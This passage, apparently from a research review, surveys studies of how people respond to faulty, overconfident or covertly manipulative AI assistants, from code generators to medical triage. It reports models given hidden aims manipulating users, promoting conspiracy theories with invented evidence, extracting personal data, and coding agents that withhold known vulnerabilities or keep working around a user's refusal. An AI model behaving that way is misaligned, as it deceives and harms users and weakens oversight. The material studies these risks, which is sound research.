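Nine of ten developers with the generator wrote an insecure database query, and all nine had used the planted suggestion. But nine of ten developers without a tool made the same kind of mistake, so the comparison gives no evidence that the generator made it more common. The planted suggestions made a large difference to the other three weaknesses, although with ten people in a group, each developer accounts for ten percentage points.

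Security experience helped only a little. The four specialists who used the generator left 12 of 16 possible weaknesses in their code, compared with 22 of 24 for the six other developers. In interviews, users of the generator said they had mainly checked whether the code worked. One specialist rejected two suggestions because the tool might be unreliable, not because the code might be insecure. The completion tool did less harm partly because its users searched the web for a starting point and already knew what they wanted to write.

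The model in that experiment is now very old. Later work with ordinary assistants suggests that people still overlook security, though it doesn't show how they would respond to a deliberately poisoned assistant. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers worked on security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot helped them write code that worked, but none wrote a fully secure solution under either condition, even though they knew that the researchers would evaluate security. Because everyone failed the strictest security test, its results don't show whether Copilot made their code less secure.

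In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only 2 participants in 14 coding sessions caught security problems the task had not mentioned. One noticed that any user could change another user's profile. The other asked the assistant about further security concerns, and it named one the participant had not considered.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), a model-only evaluation, examined agents that copied a weakness from existing code into new code. The agents identified the weakness in most of the code they reviewed afterwards, but seldom mentioned it when they delivered their work. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the concern in 11.8% of the vulnerable cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A programmer who reads only the final message will usually get no warning, even though the agent could have given one if asked. Testing the agents alone was enough to find this gap, but finding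 out whether programmers would act on a warning would take a study with people.

### Explanations that support a wrong answer

An assistant may also give persuasive reasons for accepting a mistake. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested whether the way an explanation is written can preserve trust in a wrong answer. Their 205 participants each saw 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong.

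A language model wrote the explanations, which varied in four ways:

- **Reasoning.** An explanation could use an analogy, go step by step, list the factors behind the answer, consider what would change it, admit uncertainty or reframe the question. The baseline was a plain statement.
- **Evidence.** It could cite sources and statistics, offer an equation or proof, or appeal only to what the model had learned.
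- **Tone.** The tone could be neutral, flattering or sympathetic.
- **Presentation.** Some explanations added visual emphasis, and others used only plain text.

These choices allow 7 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 126 combinations.

The trust miscalibration gap was small, with right answers scoring about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones over all ratings. For the roughly 65% of answers where participants said their trust rested on the explanation, the averages were nearly identical, at 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 5.76 and 4.47.

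The near-identical scores don't show that a good explanation can make anyone trust a wrong answer. Participants gave their reasons after seeing the answer, and someone who knew enough to reject it would probably cite that knowledge instead of the explanation. Looking only at ratings that participants based on the explanation therefore tends to leave out the people best able to recognise a mistake. The overall gap of 0.37 is a fairer summary, though it is still small on a seven-point scale.

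Difficulty had a much larger effect. Participants trusted right answers 1.29 points more than wrong ones on easy questions, but trusted wrong answers 0.20 points more on hard questions. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine (5.10 versus 4.76 for right answers) and in business. In mathematics, history and law, they trusted right answers about a point more. A test with only easy questions would have missed the areas where people most needed help.

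Explanations that cited sources and statistics in a neutral tone were among the most convincing, while those that used flattery or sympathy were generally less convincing. The ranking of individual combinations is less certain because, if the ratings were spread evenly, each combination received only about 65, of which about 16 were for right answers.

The gap also varied with age and education. It was 0.14 points among people aged 18 to 24 and 1.07 among those aged 65 and over, although the older group was small. It was 0.19 among people with less formal education and between 0.5 and 0.6 among graduates. People who already trusted AI strongly had one of the largest gaps, 1.17 points, which means they distinguished right from wrong answers better than most. Fan and colleagues describe this group as especially vulnerable because it gave wrong answers high scores, but it gave right answers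 even higher ones.

Repeated exposure made people slightly more suspicious, lowering average trust from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the session. Whether the previous answer had been right or wrong made no measurable difference to the next rating. Average trust was lower after longer runs of detected errors, at 4.1 after one and about 2.0 after ten, but the errors may not have caused the drop. Fan and colleagues counted an error as detected when someone rated a wrong answer 1 to 3, and a person who gives ten low ratings in a row is likely to give another whether or not the earlier errors had any effect.

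The ratings can't be used to calculate an acceptance rate. Three quarters of the answers were also wrong, far more than most people would tolerate from an assistant they kept using.

### Misleading confidence labels

Stated confidence, a much simpler signal than an explanation, can also mislead people. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues varied only how confident a simulated AI claimed to be. For each of 20 logic puzzles, the 184 participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own.

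The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. The confidence label was a good guide on eight puzzles (high for a right answer or low for a wrong one), misleading on seven, and medium on the other five. Advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label was a good guide and by 2 points when it was misleading.

The AI's expressed confidence had a larger effect on how people treated its correct answers than on how they treated its wrong ones. When the AI was right but expressed low confidence, the odds that someone kept a wrong first answer were about six times the odds that they corrected it. When it was right and expressed high confidence, the odds of keeping the wrong answer were about half the odds of correcting it. Confident wrong answers did lead more people to give up a correct first answer, but people who had started with the right answer still kept it more often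 than not. A red team that planted only wrong answers would have missed the larger effect.

Every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order, and each puzzle always came with the same advice and label. The experiment therefore compares eight puzzles with seven others, and some of the difference could come from the puzzles themselves. Adding participants would not fix this. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend a random order in future.

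Participants found advice more useful when the AI sounded confident, rating it 2.48 out of 4 on average, compared with 1.87 when it expressed low confidence. The difference was much smaller between advice whose confidence was justified (2.21) and advice whose confidence wasn't (2.09). A developer who chose labels by asking users which advice they found helpful would have an incentive to make the system sound more confident than it should.

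### When to plant a fault and when to test the model alone

Planting a fault is a good way to test whether a particular feature changes people's behaviour, because testers can show everyone the same fault. This let Hossain and colleagues separate the effect of more information from that of better organisation, and let Oh and colleagues separate mistakes caused by an assistant from those developers would have made anyway.

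Planting faults can't show how often real systems produce them, and testers can plant only faults they have thought of. The permission experiments also stopped measuring at the decision, so the uncorrected share in the harm formula is unknown.

A model-only evaluation is better than an experiment with people for improving an automated check. The AI safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic examples that had got past auto mode. Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Developers can test every new version of the check on the same records, whereas each new experiment with people needs new participants.

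Planted prompts also don't reproduce how an agent might react to a refusal. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that looked for another way to do what the user had just refused. Anthropic counted a dangerous command as caught as soon as the tester refused it, but a user whose agent keeps trying may have to recognise the same danger again in the next request.

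## Experiments with a model told to mislead or manipulate

Unlike a planted error, a chatbot with a hidden aim can change its argument when the user objects, and it can mislead without saying anything false. To study this, researchers give a model secret instructions, for example to steer people towards a risky investment. Participants rate a belief, talk with the model and rate the belief again. Some experiments then let them act on the belief, for example by giving up part of their payment. The researchers compare the changes with those in a control group that talks with a model that has no such aim or gets its information in another way.

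The results separate how often a model shows a harmful behaviour (propensity) from how much that behaviour changes what people believe or do (efficacy). In the harm formula, propensity corresponds to the fault rate, and efficacy roughly corresponds to the acceptance rate.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. They ran three studies in each country, on public policy, personal finance and health. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion, in contrast, offers evidence and reasons that the person can examine.

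The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions. Under explicit steering, the model had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Under non-explicit steering, it had a covert goal but was not instructed to use the tactics, and the researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. The control group read a set of cards instead of talking to a chatbot. The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to one-sided reading material.

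Participants marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged at least five messages with the model or read the cards, and then marked their view again. In the policy studies, they considered questions such as whether police should use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two food supplements, one of which worked better but had more numerous or less certain side effects.

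A view counted as reversed if it crossed the midpoint to the side the model or the cards favoured. It counted as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already on that side moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale.

Participants could then act on their views by signing a petition and donating part of a bonus to a campaign group, by asking to see a financial adviser and investing a bonus, or by asking to see a health adviser and giving up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement. Participants learned in the debriefing that the groups, funds and supplements were fictitious. The table shows the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the published counts. The rows for reversed views cover only people who began on the opposite side, and the rows for strengthened views cover everyone else.

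| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: view reversed | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
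| Health: view reversed | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In policy and finance, the chatbot changed more minds than the cards did, but it had less effect on behaviour. In finance, it nearly doubled the share of people who reversed their view but raised the share who invested their bonus by only 8 to 10 percentage points. The difference in political donations could be due to chance.

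### More manipulation without clearly more effect

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to check every response in the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, blaming or maligning an out-group, casting doubt on other people and institutions, making people doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions.

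The extra manipulation may still have had an effect. The 95% interval for the difference in reversed views, calculated from the counts, runs from a small decrease to an increase of about 10 percentage points. But a model not told to use the tactics still reversed views 14 points more often than the cards did, so most of the chatbot's advantage did not depend on that instruction.

One reason may be that a simple count of manipulative responses combines tactics associated with more persuasion and tactics associated with less. When tactics were analysed individually, conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs and actions in the direction the model was promoting. Conversations in which the model maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information were more likely to change beliefs. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning an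 out-group were the three most common tactics.

These correlations can't show that guilt backfires, because the model may have used guilt when a participant was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also tested many correlations without correcting for their number, and revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. Researchers would have to assign the tactics at random to settle the question.

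The counts are uncertain. The model that did the checking was 95% accurate on clear examples labelled by experts, but only 57% accurate on a deliberately difficult set labelled by other people. Such errors could hide a real link between a tactic and its effect.

A red team can't substitute one measure for the other. A developer who removed every appeal to fear would improve the model's propensity score, but might leave the model just as persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues would still count the tactics, because they regard an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as harmful even if it fails. They call this process harm. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the change is bad for the person.

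### Health, India and the Gemini 3 safety reports

In health, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of reversed views from 41% to 55%. Without the instruction, the model strengthened fewer views than the cards did in health but more in finance (49% compared with 42%). Overall, the two chatbot conditions differed significantly on three of the 12 outcomes, so the policy result does not hold generally. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether more frequent manipulation explains the difference in health.

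The chatbot also had the least advantage over the cards in health. Participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive there than in the other domains. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in safeguards on health kept it close to the information it was given. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements. The chatbot may therefore have seemed safer in health partly because the cards it was compared with were more persuasive.

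Results from India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to sign, pay or ask for advice in the policy and health studies, although their views strengthened less often. These comparisons combine all three conditions, including the cards, so they do not show that the model manipulated Indians more successfully. Participants who signed more petitions after talking to a chatbot might also have signed more after reading a card. The policies and investment funds also differed between countries. Still, a company that tested only in Britain would have misjudged how many Indian users would act.

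Google DeepMind had already reported efficacy results from this method in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro and in a November 2025 report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's procedure for tracking dangerous capabilities. The 2026 paper added counts of manipulative tactics and detailed results by domain and country. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the framework now includes an exploratory capability level for harmful manipulation. This level is meant to identify models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. King cautions that behaviour in a controlled study doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

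### Hidden aims in everyday advice

The gap between manipulative language and its effect also appears in ordinary requests for advice. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in Britain and the United States each chose a question they might plausibly ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing, and talked with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Depending on the condition, the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as promoting risky investments or making the user dependent on it, a benevolent hidden aim, or no hidden aim. People whose chatbot had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief.

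Shen and colleagues then applied existing methods for detecting manipulation to the transcripts. Eight of the nine resulting scores had almost no correlation (−0.05 to 0.04) with how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, a rating of how persuasive the conversation was overall, had a correlation of 0.14. Language models asked to predict each person's final rating did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual change.

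Those two results are not directly comparable. The models making predictions were given each person's starting position, which helps because someone who begins at 95 has little room to rise. They also predicted the direction of the change, whereas the researchers compared the detectors' scores with its size in either direction. That size averaged 15.7 points, but it includes movement against the direction the model was pushing and the random variation expected when people use a slider twice. Even a good detector of manipulation would not be expected to predict either. The near-zero correlations are therefore weaker evidence against the detectors than they seem, although they fit Google DeepMind's finding.

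*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan et al., 2025) compared chatbots instructed to extract personal information from users with harmless ones in a randomised trial of 502 people. The malicious chatbots obtained significantly more information. The most effective strategies relied on the social side of conversation, and users saw little risk in them. The outcome here is an action instead of a belief, and users can't take back an address once they have disclosed it, so avoiding the harm depends on whether they notice the manipulation before they answer.

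### Conspiracy theories and later correction

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) extended the conspiracy experiments of January 2026 to four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model instructed to argue for or against it. In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects in the second study, so its safeguards offered no visible protection.

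Participants would not have helped much in identifying the problem. In the first study, they rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than those against it, and their trust in AI rose more after they heard the arguments for it.

The researchers then told participants who had heard the case for the conspiracy that the model had misled them, and used a second conversation to rebut its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. This is good evidence that a specific correction works when given promptly. It doesn't show how well a correction would work weeks later, or how many people would have discovered the deception themselves. A real manipulator would not correct the false claims, so the share of people who would stay misled outside the laboratory is unknown.

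In the third study, an instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 for the ordinary model. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not promote the theory as instructed, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average in those conversations. The accuracy instruction left the model's ability to argue against conspiracies largely intact.

Removing false statements did not remove the effect entirely, because a model can mislead by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. Belief rose by 11.5 points even in the most accurate quarter of conversations in which the ordinary model promoted a theory. A red team that only checked transcripts for false claims would have missed much of this effect.

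The fourth study compared four newer models. The researchers permitted all of them to invent evidence, but left their normal safeguards in place.

| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it did so | Claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

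Among the three models that usually obeyed, the one with the fewest false claims raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but here too, counting bad behaviour would have ranked the models differently from measuring their effect on people. GPT-5.2, by contrast, mostly argued against the conspiracy despite its instructions, and a tester could have learned that from the transcripts without recruiting anybody. When a model refuses outright, a model-only evaluation is cheaper and gives the same result.

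The results also depend on which outcome is measured. In the fourth study, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. For ethical reasons nobody posted anything, so the study measured intentions. Arguments against the theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by less than 9 points with every model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they believe privately.

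### Disclosing manipulation while it happens

If users seldom recognise manipulation, a separate program could point it out. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat interface that does this. After the chatbot's third reply, the interface shows a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it labels each reply that contains a manipulative tactic. Users can click to see the manipulative wording, an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve.

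In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Their beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards that aim without the disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. People who saw the disclosures also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 among those who did not.

Most participants did not confront the chatbot, however. Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages from the group with disclosures. About 41% showed no resistance, and 28% disputed the content of the advice. Fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. A tester who counted only accusations of manipulation would have concluded that the disclosures had failed.

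The 78% is probably close to the best such an interface could achieve, because the chatbot recorded its planned tactic before each reply and the interface took its labels from that record. No real manipulator would provide one. When the researchers tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, their classifier barely agreed with human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. The experiment also tested the notice, labels and explanations together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

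*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that does not need the chatbot's cooperation. A separate language model reads the conversation and looks for five "dark patterns", or ways of steering users against their interests: flattery, bias towards a brand, pretending to have human experiences, slipping in topics the user did not raise, and harmful advice. When it detects one, a cartoon dog on the screen barks.

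The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used each pattern once per task. They could flag any message they found suspicious. After each pattern, they had to make a choice, such as between two hotels. The chatbot described one hotel warmly and the other flatly, although the first had lower ratings and cost more. Participants who chose the first hotel had complied with the chatbot's steering.

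Four in five participants flagged none of the messages containing dark patterns. Warnings that users could dismiss reduced compliance from 71.7% in the control group to 53.7%, but did not make people significantly more likely to flag messages or to report noticing the patterns. Flag rates therefore understated how much the warnings helped. People may have heeded the warnings without thinking of the messages as manipulative, or may not have bothered to flag them while working on something else.

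Poonsiriwong and colleagues expected the warnings to work best when users had to write a reply before continuing. Compliance in that group was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from the control group or the group with dismissible warnings. Briefing people about dark patterns in advance did not significantly reduce compliance either. With an average of 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from these designs.

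A general warning can be even easier to provide, since it requires no detector. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked with a model instructed to change their political views. Some first read a short text explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that such models may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 59%. This was about two points on a 100-point scale, because the conversations had changed views little to begin with. Telling people which side the model would argue for added no measurable protection.

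This result also suggests that DISARM's opening notice may have produced a good part of the effect attributed to its detailed labels. Only an experiment comparing the two directly could confirm that.

None of these studies separates better judgement from general caution. Everyone in the DISARM experiment talked to a harmful chatbot. In the Watchdog experiment, some of the suggestions that counted as steering were harmless in themselves, so rejecting them was not always an improvement. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in AI generally, but did not settle whether warnings also block beneficial persuasion, which they recommend testing.

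### Objections to these experiments

Changing somebody's mind isn't harmful in itself. Someone who reconsiders facial recognition after hearing arguments against it may be better informed, and Google DeepMind's finance studies counted a move into the stable fund the same as a move into the risky one. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because it includes changes that resulted from legitimate arguments. But they argue that researchers can't ethically cause serious harm in an experiment, that small effects on individuals may add up to a large one across a society, and that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails. Their definition is deliberately wider than the one in the EU's AI Act, which bans manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

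The last of these replies is a good reason to count manipulative tactics, but it doesn't show that a change of belief is a harm. Even under explicit steering, about 70% of the model's responses in the policy studies contained none of the eight tactics, so much of the persuasion may have been legitimate. The studies didn't compare the manipulative chatbot with one that argues for the same side openly and honestly. The difference between their effects would be the effect of manipulation.

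The objection is weaker for the conspiracy experiments. According to an automatic fact-check, 91% of the theories participants discussed were false, so people who came to believe them more had almost certainly been misled. The objection is strongest in politics, where a warning that halves persuasion may also stop people from being persuaded by a good argument.

Another objection, that testing a model told to manipulate reveals little about a model that isn't, doesn't apply when the concern is deliberate misuse, because a dishonest company or political campaign could write the same instructions. King describes the Google DeepMind studies as simulated misuse, and Costello and colleagues wanted to know how effectively a bad actor could use these models to mislead people.

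The objection is serious if the concern is manipulation that nobody asked for. Akbulut and colleagues point out that 8.8% of responses contained manipulative tactics even when the model had no instruction to use them and had been told not to deceive. But that model still had a covert goal. A version asked simply to help participants decide used the tactics in 1.9% of its responses, but it was tested only with simulated participants, whose conversations generally contained more manipulation than those of real participants. Smith and colleagues accept that manipulation in practice emerges more often from training than from an explicit instruction, and they recommend testing models that learned to manipulate through training.

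So far, these experiments mainly measure how often users accept manipulation that an operator has ordered. The rates may not hold for a model that was rewarded in training for keeping users engaged. An experiment that ends after ten messages would also miss the gradual harms that Ibrahim and colleagues describe.

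## The same tasks with the model alone, with simulated users and with people

Running the same tasks with and without users is the most direct way to find out what a user-response study adds to a model-only evaluation. The best-known comparison comes from medicine, where doctors can agree on the right answers in advance. The comparison also matters in practice because many people use AI chatbots for health information. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults said they had done so in the past year.

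### A trial of medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems that begin in everyday life, such as a 20-year-old student suddenly getting a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant medical conditions. Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios. They said what kind of care they needed, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and which medical conditions had led them to that choice.

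Three groups could each consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group. They also gave the full scenarios and the same questions directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care when tested alone |
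|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

When tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as participants using the models, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

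The gap of 60 percentage points in identifying conditions probably overstates how much worse people did than the model alone. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so longer answers had more chances to match, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The level of care had one right answer, and the gap on that question was about 12 points, which for Llama 3 could have been due to chance. The level of care also matters more to a patient, because it determines how soon they see a doctor.

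### Where the information was lost

Some of the loss occurred before the models answered. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% of tests in which the model was given the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the user added more symptoms later. One person playing a patient with gallstones did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

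Participants then left out many of the correct suggestions they received, and much of this second loss is under-reliance. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

The models made mistakes of their own. One recommended an incomplete US telephone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar words, GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign, though Bean and colleagues present the difference in advice as inconsistency. A doctor would probably have asked the first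 person how the headache began.

People who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical questions, although they had done no better. A satisfaction survey would therefore have overstated how much the model helped.

The participants were not ill, which limits the trial. Someone acting out a written scenario may forget a detail that a person in pain would mention at once. But a frightened patient may explain things less clearly than a calm volunteer, so real patients could do better or worse.

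### What exam questions and simulated patients predicted

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models scored higher on these questions than their users did on the matching scenarios in 56 of 60 comparisons, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

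The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated users, which are language models that play the part of a person. They gave GPT-4o each scenario and told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants.

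Simulated patients also varied far less than real people. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. The slope relating simulated and human scores was between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care, and zero or slightly negative for conditions; an exact match would have given a slope of 1. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise and don't rule out a moderate relationship.

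In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) found a similar mismatch outside medicine. They turned 396 questions from a standard multiple-choice benchmark into 7,336 conversations between people and two models. The models' accuracy when working alone did not predict the accuracy of people using them. But training a simulated user on some of these conversations raised the correlation between its results and those of real users by more than 20 points on questions it had not seen. Simulated users may therefore become more useful once researchers have real conversations to train them on.

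### Newer trials, and users who benefit

Participants in the British trial used their models between August and October 2024, so the results are for models that are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether the people using them will do better too.

Some users benefit from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, those with a model chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with the model were right, and none of the others were. Medical students know which symptoms matter and can judge whether a suggestion fits, both of which members of the public found difficult in the British trial.

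The design of the tool also matters. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* compared ChatGPT with Ada, an app that asks users about their symptoms. Members of the public judged how urgent a case was before and after using one of the two. Ada raised their accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%, while accuracy with ChatGPT stayed at about 54%. ChatGPT users did become more cautious, however. They correctly identified fewer of the cases that needed only care at home (8.1%, down from 16.3%) and more of the emergencies (90.9%, up from 68.2%), though the increase for emergencies could be due to chance.

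Even Ada's users ignored most of its good advice. They switched to the right answer in 63 of the 170 cases where their first answer was wrong and Ada's was right, a relative AI reliance of 0.37. They kept their right first answer in 21 of the 29 cases where Ada's was wrong, a relative self-reliance of 0.72. Improving Ada's accuracy would help only if people became more willing to accept its advice.

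Experts can instead rely on a model too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports 736 decisions by 46 physicians who treat skin conditions. Their invitation did not mention that the model's answers or citations would sometimes be wrong. As the title indicates, the physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they should not have. Looking at clinical medicine more widely, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (2026) that people working with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone, though they describe the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

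A model can also take over deciding what to ask. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports a study in which physicians watched every conversation and could stop it. They never stopped one on the safety grounds set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. The study took place at one hospital and had no comparison group, and Google's parent company funded it. Even with no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could be up to about 3%.

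None of these trials repeats the British one with a current model. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* comes closer, because it compares people who use a language model with people who search the internet. The trial is complete, but its results do not appear to be public yet.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

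OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it without users that month in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 case descriptions and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a friend who played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring the problem at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

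The chatbot under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 responses about emergencies (51.6%), meaning it rated the case as less urgent than it was. All 64 responses concerned either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The chatbot made no such errors in another 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, which brings the combined rate to 17%. Neither rate estimates how often the chatbot would fail in real emergencies, because the testers chose the mix of cases.

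The prompt required the chatbot to use only the information in the message, answer with a single letter and choose even if it would normally ask a question first. According to Pulse, a news site for doctors, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested that objection twice in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They first gave five models 17 new scenarios. Accuracy rose from 63.6% under the original restrictions to 70.1% when the messages read like a patient's and the models could answer freely. In an asthma case, where the effect was much larger, three models recommended emergency care in 0, 4 and 6 of 25 attempts when they had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when they answered in their own words.

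An early version of the paper concluded that the format caused the failures, not the models' capability. The second test complicated this conclusion. The researchers ran the 60 original cases through six models, changing the wording of the message and the form of the answer but not the medical facts.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct urgency | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
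| Original | Letter, with the original restrictions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, free-form answers to patient-style messages scored worst. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew the general claim that natural conversation restores the models' performance and made the paper's title more cautious.

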